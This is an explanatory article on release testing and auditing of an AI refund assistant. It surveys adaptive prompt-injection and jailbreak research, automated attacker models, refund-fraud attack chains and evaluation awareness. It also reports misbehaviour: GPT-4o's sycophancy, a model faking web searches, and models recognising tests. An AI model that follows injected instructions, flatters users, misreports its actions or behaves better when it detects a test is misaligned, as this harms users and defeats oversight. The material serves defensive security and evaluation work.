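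Rerunning a failed gate until it passes can let a bad release through. If a gate catches a certain regression 80% of the time and the team may run it three times, a release with that regression has a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of passing at least once. The decision to release should therefore take the results of all attempts into account.

Sequential tests account in advance for repeated looks at the results. The best known, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score of how much better the results fit one attack success rate than another. For the refund assistant, these rates could be an unacceptable 5% and an acceptable 2%. A successful attack is 2.5 times as likely at 5% as at 2%, so it adds ln 2.5, or 0.916, to the score. A failed attack is slightly less likely at 5%, so it subtracts 0.031.

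The error rates determine where the test stops. With a 5% chance of a false block and a 20% chance of a missed regression, the gate blocks the release when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05), or 2.77, and passes it when the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95), or −1.56. The gate would block the release after four successful attacks in the first twenty runs, or pass it after 51 failed attacks in a row.

By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 110 runs on average if the true rate is 2% and slightly more if it is 5%. A fixed-size test against the same known 2% rate takes about 190. The sequential test needs more runs on average for rates in between, and any one test can run long by chance, so the gate needs a maximum number of runs after which it sends the case to a person.

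A quick pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. After 51 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6% by the rule of three. A pass means only that the results fit one of two explanations better than the other, and the test is designed with a one-in-five chance of missing a regression.

### AgentAssay's savings

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on five models, using online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. The experiments took 7,605 trials and cost $227. In the main comparison, a sequential test used 22 runs, compared with 100 for a fixed test.

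That saving is close to the best possible, because every run passed and the sequential test therefore stopped after the same 22 runs each time. Bhardwaj's worked example is more realistic. In it, an agent that passes 90% of the time would need about 52 runs on average instead of 109, a saving of about half. The example gives 34 runs for an agent whose pass rate has fallen to 80%, but the formula printed beside it gives about 54.

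The figure of 100 runs is about right for testing, with 90% power, whether a new version has fallen to 80% when the old version's rate is known to be exactly 90%. But a gate usually has to measure both versions, which adds uncertainty about the old version's score. By the formula used above, comparing 90% with 80% then takes about 215 runs of each version, and a common variant gives 217. For pipelines, Bhardwaj recommends a maximum of 30 runs per scenario to detect drops of 15 points or more. A 15-point drop could mean that the attack success rate has risen from 2% to 17%, and a shop that pays out money would want to detect a much smaller rise.

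AgentAssay also evaluates "behavioural fingerprints", which summarise each run by features such as the tools the agent called, the length of its output and the cost. Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while pass/fail tests had 0%. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no regression for the pass/fail tests to detect. Bhardwaj did not deliberately introduce regressions, and says experiments that do so are still in preparation. The fingerprints may have detected changes that no user would mind.

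The experiments also did not include attacks. A fingerprint could easily miss a false refund that differs from an honest one only in the amount, as in the Amazon study. A changed fingerprint is a sensible reason to test further, but not to block a release.

The "100%" saving comes from analysing stored records of earlier runs, which requires no new model calls. These records can answer questions about past behaviour, such as whether the agent ever broke a certain rule. A version that has never run has no records, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that checking it for regressions requires live runs. Reusing the old version's results can at most halve the cost of the comparison.

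Cost is still a serious problem for some agents. Bhardwaj estimates that one run of a complex agent on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. The experiments used much simpler agents, whose model fees averaged less than half a cent per trial. (The $227 total works out at 3 cents per trial, so it probably includes other expenses.) At half a cent each, the 920 runs the shop needs to detect a rise from 2% to 5% would cost less than $5, but at $5 to $15 each they would cost $4,600 to $13,800. Sequential testing is therefore worthwhile mainly for agents that do long, expensive work.

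### When a low rate is still too high

Suppose testing at the gate establishes that only 0.1% of attacks succeed. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts will still succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63%. To keep that probability below 5%, the success rate would have to be about 0.005%. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low takes more than 58,000 runs without a single successful attack.

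The shop will usually do better to limit the attempts and the damage, for example by capping the number of refund requests per customer and blocking payments to new accounts. One success in 1,000 attempts is tolerable if refunds are capped at £50, but not if it reveals another customer's address. The assistant probably shouldn't have access to other customers' addresses at all.

The simple formula also assumes that every attack has the same chance of working. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the chances differ. The researchers made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, then tried to predict how many of the requests an attacker would get through within 1,000 attempts at each.

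Putting each request's measured success rate into the formula underestimates the risk. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% will show no successes in 100 attempts 61% of the time. The formula then gives it a risk of zero, although 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce a success. Feng and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the spread of success rates across all the requests, which allows for some that could succeed but had not yet done so. Their predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 when the measured rates were used directly.

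They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful after 15. The ranking of two versions of the refund assistant could reverse in the same way, so a gate that compares only the success rate per attempt might favour the version that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that a team can't expect to see one before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate their frequency from a test much smaller than deployment. The researchers measure the probability that each query produces a harmful response, even if the model hasn't yet given one. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and the researchers found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of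 queries grows.

The method converts each of the ten highest probabilities in the test, *p*, to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). The highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

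A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, and the method's forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text or keyword. This takes less computation than sampling whole replies but leaves out other harmful answers. The main obstacle to using the method as a security gate is its assumption that later queries will resemble the test queries and that attackers won't adapt. The shop's 60 attacks are its staff's guesses rather than a random sample of what thieves will send.

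Angell and colleagues measured each query's probability of producing a harmful reply with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing needs. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration when they count those replies. If a reply is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a reply. This technique, called importance sampling, could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

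The same study found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly alter the chance of a harmful reply. The researchers had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from another. The study's method also requires access to the model's weights, so a provider could use it but a shop that rents its model could not.

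A company can get better test cases for forecasting ordinary failures by reusing real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this method at OpenAI. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and later compared these with the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

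For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

The shop could forecast wrongful refusals the same way, using simulated tools and removing customers' personal details. The approach would be less useful for attacks, which are rare in past conversations and may change after release. Williams and colleagues note that even a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

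## What a passed gate does not show

Suppose the late-parcel sentence passes the gate, after enough runs to make luck an unlikely explanation. Someone at the shop concludes: "It passed, so it is safe to release." That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. The tests cover every kind of failure that would matter.
2. Attacks collected from earlier versions are a fair test of this one.
3. Real attackers will do no better than the test attacks.
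4. The assistant did well because it resists attacks in general, and not because someone fitted it to the tests or because it recognised them.

Any of these can be false while the gate works exactly as its designers intended.

### Two releases that passed their checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before the launch the company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, ran safety tests that could block the release, and let a small number of users try the new version.

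The automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree too much, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it decided to release the new version. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began fully restoring the old version on Monday.

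Gradual rollout is often used to catch problems that a test suite misses, but here the small user trial gave a misleading result. People often approve of replies that agree with them, so approval was a poor measure of whether the model agreed too much. OpenAI thinks a similar problem arose in training, where a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone.

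OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and user trials look good.

A year later, Anthropic had a similar experience with a much smaller change. Before its programming assistant, Claude Code, moved to Opus 4.7, a rather wordy model, the team added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and the line went live on 16 April 2026. While investigating complaints about quality, the company used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic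 withdrew the line on 20 April.

The same investigation uncovered a bug that had passed even more checks. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, several kinds of automated test and daily use by Anthropic's staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and few tests include a pause that long.

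Anthropic now runs a broad test suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it is adding gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the company relies on it. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version customers get.

These were failures of behaviour and quality, not security breaches. But a security suite can have the same kind of gap, which will probably last longer. Users complained about the flattery and the forgetfulness, but a thief who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain, so the shop may not find out until someone checks the accounts.

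Listing the attacker's goals against the entry points can reveal gaps in the tests. With twenty goals and four entry points (emails, order notes, supplier pages and saved memory), the shop has 80 combinations, so the 60 attacks in its quick run leave at least 20 untested. The nightly suite has room for all 80. The list can contain only goals that someone has thought of, but it is still worth making because known risks can also go untested. OpenAI's staff, for example, had thought of sycophancy but had no release test for it.

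### Attacks that worked on an earlier version

Fixed suites grow mainly by adding attacks that once succeeded. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested how well such attacks carry over between four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automated search evolved a varied collection of jailbreaks against each generation, in three separate runs. Mitra then replayed every collection on the other three generations. An attack counted as a success if a judge model classified the reply as harmful and not a refusal.

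On the generation they had evolved against, between 12.3% and 33.7% of the attacks succeeded. On any other generation, only 1.4% to 7.9% did.

With rates like these, a fixed suite can get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose a team built its suite from attacks evolved on Gemma 2, where 19.0% succeed. Fewer than 7% of them succeed on Gemma 3, so the new model looks much safer. But a fresh search against Gemma 3 had a success rate of 33.7%, the highest of the four generations. The suite's result is misleading because the team chose the attacks for breaking the old model, and almost any different model will resist some of them.

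Mitra's numbers are rough. With three runs per model, six results can be divided between two models in 20 ways, two of which separate the groups completely. Even complete separation would therefore arise by chance 10% of the time, and Mitra calls the pattern directional rather than significant. A larger judge model also confirmed only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it reviewed.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, had the opposite impression after building an automated jailbreak search and running it against 36 models. Attacks found on an early model, such as Grok-2, often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 "with minimal adaptation", though they did not measure how often.

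The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Alotaibi and Ahmed used a judge that sorted replies into compliance and refusal, and the first version of Mitra's study similarly counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success. By that looser measure, 44% to 46% of the replayed attacks succeeded on Gemma 3, though most of the replies were harmless. An old attack may also fail word for word but work again after a little editing, in which case a fixed suite would miss a weakness that a thief would find.

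The two developers' upgrades may also have differed in kind. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models given the same safety training. Some pairs came from the same pretraining run (the long first stage of training) and others from separate runs on the same data. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on its partner in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs. The prompts that most often broke one model were still about 93% as effective on a model from another run, so the change was mainly in the ranking. These models had at most a billion parameters, and the figures may not hold for the large models that companies rent. Still, the results suggest that a newly pretrained model needs a fresh search for attacks more than a retuned one does.

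Alotaibi and Ahmed also report a success rate of 100% on every model they attacked. Their search continued until the judge accepted a reply, which in one case took 5,589 queries, so the figure doesn't show that all models are equally weak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) looked for jailbreaks that work more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found none in recent Claude and GPT models, even with expert guidance, but found some in two other models.

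Published attacks can also stop working. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tried four on GPT-5.6 Sol, and all four had a 0% success rate. For two of them, OpenAI's filters blocked the long prompts before the model received them, so those two results don't measure the model's own resistance. The study's own newer attack still worked, though much less well than on earlier models. A gate built from the four older attacks would have passed GPT-5.6 Sol despite its weakness to the newer one.

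Old attacks are still useful for checking that known vulnerabilities stay fixed. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reproduced 30 published attacks and found that 20 of them succeeded at least half the time on at least six of the ten models tested. But it warns that small or outdated test suites miss newer kinds of attack.

The usual remedy is to keep the tests hidden and replace them regularly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. The organisers published the test software but withheld most of the successful attacks, and they hope to update the benchmark every quarter with new competitions. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,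 from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team that wants its tests to stay useful should therefore collect attacks against the most robust model it can test.

Even this hidden set soon became less useful as a test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks. The organisers had given each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models so that it could improve them. Training on those attacks may therefore explain some of the models' later success.

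### Attackers who revise their messages

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used stored attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure but used adaptive attacks with a large computing budget, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences.

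| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

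Stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign, so a gate that used those attacks would have passed both defences.

The rates in the table aren't comparable because the tests differed. Some of the attackers also had help that a thief wouldn't get, such as the filter's confidence score after each try. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50.0% for other adaptive attacks against a group of defences that included PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. That is well below what Nasr and colleagues reported, but far above what the stored attacks had suggested.

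In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 32,000 prompt injections that a browsing agent had met on live websites. Replayed unchanged, these succeeded on only a few per cent of tasks. When an attacking model revised them using the agent's responses, the success rate averaged 78.79%. Real attackers may not be this persistent yet, so a fixed suite may give a fair idea of how an agent handles the crude attacks that are common today, but a poor idea of how it handles an attacker who revises an attack after a refusal.

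The attacker's strength can matter as much as the target's. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a team of cooperating attack agents and used it to test several models in 100 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the target used an unrelated tool with exactly the details the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the attackers succeeded within 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
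|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared fully secure until the researchers used the same model to attack it. With the full budget of up to 320 attempts, the attacks succeeded in 34% of scenarios. The researchers had switched off Google's protections outside the model, and the actions they asked for weren't necessarily harmful, so a finished product might resist attacks better. But the comparison shows how a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the product, because attackers may get a better model within months.

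An adaptive test can also produce a false pass if the attack is too weak. *RAISED* (2026), a study of a defence, tried a published attack tool that learns from its successful attempts. Against most combinations of model and defence, the tool had no successes to learn from. The study concludes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Ma and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks sometimes did worse than the stored ones, mostly against weak defences that blunt commands could already beat. A thief can use either kind of attack, so the shop should count a goal as reached if either one reaches it.

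Attack tools that anyone can download may be especially weak. Kurakin and colleagues tested one against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external protections switched on, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios. Their own attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 within 25 queries.

Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences for secrets in a prompt, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used ordinary code to check each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can do this well because the secrets to look for are known in advance. For the refund assistant, the equivalent is payment software that checks each refund against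 the order.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested a defence that works outside the model. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for standard attacks. According to the paper, this was the only adaptive attack tested, and it may have been too weak to prove much.

### Tuning the assistant until it passes

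When an edit fails the gate, the natural response is to reword the prompt and try again. Each new wording, like each rerun of a failed gate, is another chance to pass by luck. If ten wordings all have a true attack success rate of 5% and each is tested over 300 runs, the lowest measured rate will be about 3% by chance alone.

Rewording the prompt can also fit it to the specific attacks in the suite. If one attack is a stored email that claims a supervisor's approval, the developer might add "supervisors never approve refunds by email". The system then passes that test but may still refund a thief who mentions the regional manager instead. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, compares this with the repeated use of a validation set, the data developers consult while adjusting a model. Over time, developers select methods that suit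 the test.

RPO, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, is an almost pure example of this. It uses an automatic search to find prompt text that stops a collection of known attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with prompt-based defences like RPO and the kinds that worked without them.

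The standard precaution is to hold some tests back, as *Measuring what Matters* recommends. The shop could let developers use 40 of its 60 attacks during development and have someone else run the other 20 just before release. If the final prompt stops nearly all of the 40 but often fails on the 20, the developers have probably fitted it to the tests they could see. But each time they learn the hidden result and try again, they may fit the prompt slightly to the hidden tests too. The shop should therefore move used attacks to the visible set and write new hidden ones.

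### Leaked tests and recognised tests

A model can also fit a test because its developer trained it on the answers, perhaps by accident. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model, one trained on ordinary examples and the other on ordinary examples plus the contents of six benchmarks, repeated three times. The second copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, and the first averaged 42.5%. The benchmarks included mathematics and science questions, not attacks, but the experiment shows that leaked items can raise a score.

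The evidence on security is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten models that act as safety filters and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts not taken from public benchmarks. The study suggests that the filters' training may have included the public prompts, but the new prompts could also have been harder.

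Unlike memorising the answer to a leaked exam question, training a model to refuse a published attack is useful in itself, because it makes customers safer from that attack. The model should therefore pass the test, but the result is much weaker evidence of how it handles attacks the provider has never seen.

Rewording old tests probably isn't enough. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that preserved the meaning of the questions gave a significant improvement across all the benchmarks tested. Entirely new questions look more promising. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked three leading models to guess missing parts of test questions, and they succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. Attacks with new pretexts are therefore likely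 to serve the shop better than paraphrases of old ones. Keeping the new attacks private also helps, but every test run sends them to the model's provider, so the shop should check whether its contract allows the provider to train on them.

Even a new test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models to tell evaluation prompts from ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.7 for every model. The models' internal activity therefore carries some information about whether a prompt is a test, but a model need not act on it.

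*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models from seven families and distinguished recognising a test from behaving differently because of it. Signs of recognition survived when the researchers rewrote the prompts, so changing a few words won't necessarily disguise a test. According to the paper, safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

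The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic names, dates and order histories instead of fifty customers called "Test User". To check for a difference directly, staff could place a few real orders from their own accounts, send the live assistant the same attacks that the gate uses, and compare the results. If the live assistant pays out more often than the test copy, it is less secure than the gate's results suggest, whether because the assistant recognises the tests or because the two systems differ in some other way.

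### OpenAI's continuous attacker for Atlas

If stored attacks become outdated and attackers keep improving, one option is to search continually for new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browsing agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats this several times before it produces a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over real attackers because outsiders can't see the agent's reasoning.

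In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It had already released one such agent to all Atlas users. Engineers also use the records of successful attacks to improve the protections around the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in its prompt. OpenAI watches for real attacks too, imitates their techniques in the simulator and strengthens the defences again. The attacker then continues its search against the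 improved agent.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check its confirmation requests carefully, which limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

The announcement gave no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), about a later attacking model, does report some success rates. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained using GPT-Red's attacks. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct prompt injections worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

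The 0.05% figure warrants the same caution as any result on a test that developers have trained against. OpenAI measured success in situations it had kept out of training, which is a good precaution, but it used the same attacker whose attacks had helped train the model. A different attacker might find other weaknesses. OpenAI also plans to keep using human and outside testers.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, a system much like the refund assistant. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

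The shop can run a smaller version of this process. Twenty goals with 150 attempts each make 3,000 runs, which take about half an hour with ten running at once, plus the time the attacking model needs to write its messages. A weekly search is practical for a simple assistant. The shop should update the attacker as better models appear, but keep running the old one alongside the new one for a while, or it will face the same uncertainty as in Franco's comparison. Unlike OpenAI, the shop can't retrain its rented model when an attack succeeds, so it has to fix the parts around the model.

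## What a periodic audit can establish

The team's choices create blind spots in the shop's weekly search for new attacks. The team lists the twenty goals the attacking model pursues, builds the copy it attacks, and decides which results matter. An outside firm has made none of these choices. What the firm can establish depends on the job the shop gives it, because "audit" can mean several different kinds of work.

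### Penetration tests, certificates and frontier audits

| | Penetration test | Certification | Audit of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Security testers | An accredited assessment or accounting firm | Specialist evaluators, often from several organisations |
| Usual access | The running system, sometimes with code and documents | Policies, records and staff | Several models, internal documents and staff |
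| Time | Days or weeks | Days or weeks, with regular return visits | Weeks to years |
| What the report asserts | The testers got this far, by these steps | The company runs the controls that a standard requires | The developer's safety claims hold, with a stated level of confidence |

A penetration test gives evidence about the system. Two testers might spend a week on the refund assistant and report the exact emails that got them a £50 refund they weren't owed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that success and failure in such a test are not equally informative. If the testers break in easily, real attackers with similar skills probably can too, but if they fail, an attacker with more time or skill may still succeed.

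A certificate gives evidence about the organisation. The best-known examples in security are ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an American framework for reporting on a service company's controls. An assessor might check that a second person approves every prompt edit and that the records show this happening. According to Brundage and colleagues, such assessments are mature and widely used, and some leading AI developers commission them, but outside assessment of weaknesses specific to AI is far less developed. A shop could hold a valid certificate even if its assistant paid any customer who mentioned a supervisor. It could also pass a penetration test and let an employee change the live prompt without review the next day.

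An audit of a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models, is meant to cover both. Brundage and colleagues define it as independent verification of the developer's safety and security claims, using confidential information. They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. For example, a developer's main product may be well protected while an internal tool with wider permissions goes unexamined. The shop can make the same mistake if it audits the customers' assistant but not the staff version, which has no refund limit.

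### Four levels of assurance

The proposal comes from AVERI, a research institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, together with authors from many other organisations. It grades audits by how much confidence they can support:

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
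| 2, moderate | Months | Also test logs, release decisions, past incidents and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything inside the models, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also the computing hardware, tamper-evident logs and sites inspected at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

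The sample conclusions show how much the levels differ. At level 1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, they might report that they had repeated the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Auditors need internal records to make the level 2 statement, which covers the company's procedure as well as its model.

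Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was the highest anyone had achieved by January 2026, and that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They roughly estimate that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 at least $1 million, far more than a shop would pay to have one assistant examined. Some of the authors work for organisations that carry out these assessments and would gain from more demand. That is a reason for caution about how many audits they recommend, but it makes their long list of what audits can't detect more credible.

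### Attacks that cross several components

Some attacks use parts of the business that the gate's test copy leaves out. Suppose the payment software limits refunds to £50 per order, and the website lets customers split a purchase into separate orders. Both features work as intended, but a thief can split a £400 purchase into eight orders and make eight false claims of £50, and the assistant judges each one separately. The gate can't find this attack because its test copy contains invented orders and no website. A penetration tester who works on the whole shop might find it in an afternoon.

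In NVISO's more technical example of such a chain, a prompt injection leads to a tool call that gives the attacker wider permissions. The testers' contract has to allow for attacks like these. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of AI developers seldom check whether an attacker can split a harmful task among several accounts, although researchers have demonstrated this and companies have since found real cases.

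Outsiders can also raise problems that the team didn't list. A tester might notice that the assistant confirms whether any given email address belongs to a customer. This isn't one of the shop's twenty goals, so no test covers it, but it would help someone send fraudulent messages to the shop's customers. An auditor who only reruns the shop's tests will mostly confirm what the shop already knows. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen their inquiry if they find something unexpected.

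Companies can also run a bug bounty all year, paying outsiders for the weaknesses they report. NVISO cites figures from HackerOne, which runs such programmes, showing a 540% rise in valid prompt-injection reports in 2025. HackerOne has a commercial interest in the trend, and a percentage rise doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or how quickly companies repaired them.

### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

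One large data set seems to favour automated over manual testing. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attack attempts on Crucible, their company's public practice site. Over 400 days, 1,674 users tried 30 challenges, such as getting a protected model to reveal a hidden code. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

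These success rates are per case. Each case is one user's work on one challenge, and it counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. The "automated" group also includes people who did part of the work by hand. Of its 347 cases, 160 were purely automated, of which 76.9% succeeded, and 187 were mixed, of which 63.1% succeeded.

Mulla and colleagues also report a large difference in the number of attempts, with averages of 472.5 per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But at that average, the 868 automated sessions would make about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole data set. The averages fit the total if they are per user per challenge instead of per session. On that reading, manual users solved a challenge about once in 17 attempts, and users of automation about once in 680. Automation succeeded more often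 overall because its users made about 59 times as many attempts.

In the study, one user's program needed 614 attempts to read a protected database table, while a person working by hand extracted a hidden code on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle game.

Even the overall advantage may not come from automation. People who can write an attack program may be better attackers to begin with, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. Mulla and colleagues also note that users had little reason to automate easy challenges, which could hide some of the benefit. The researchers began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests automated and those with ten or fewer manual, so the two groups differed in number of attempts partly by definition.

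The results apply only partly to audits. Crucible's users knew what they were looking for, and the site confirmed each success at once. Many were probably beginners, since 41.1% never solved a challenge. A professional auditor can read the code, interview staff and look for problems nobody has named. A fixed test suite isn't much like Crucible's automation either, because many of the users' programs adapted their attacks to the replies. The data support the study's advice to let people choose promising lines of attack and have programs try the variations. Auditors can also work this way, so the comparison doesn't favour gates over audits.

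### How far manual and automated findings overlap

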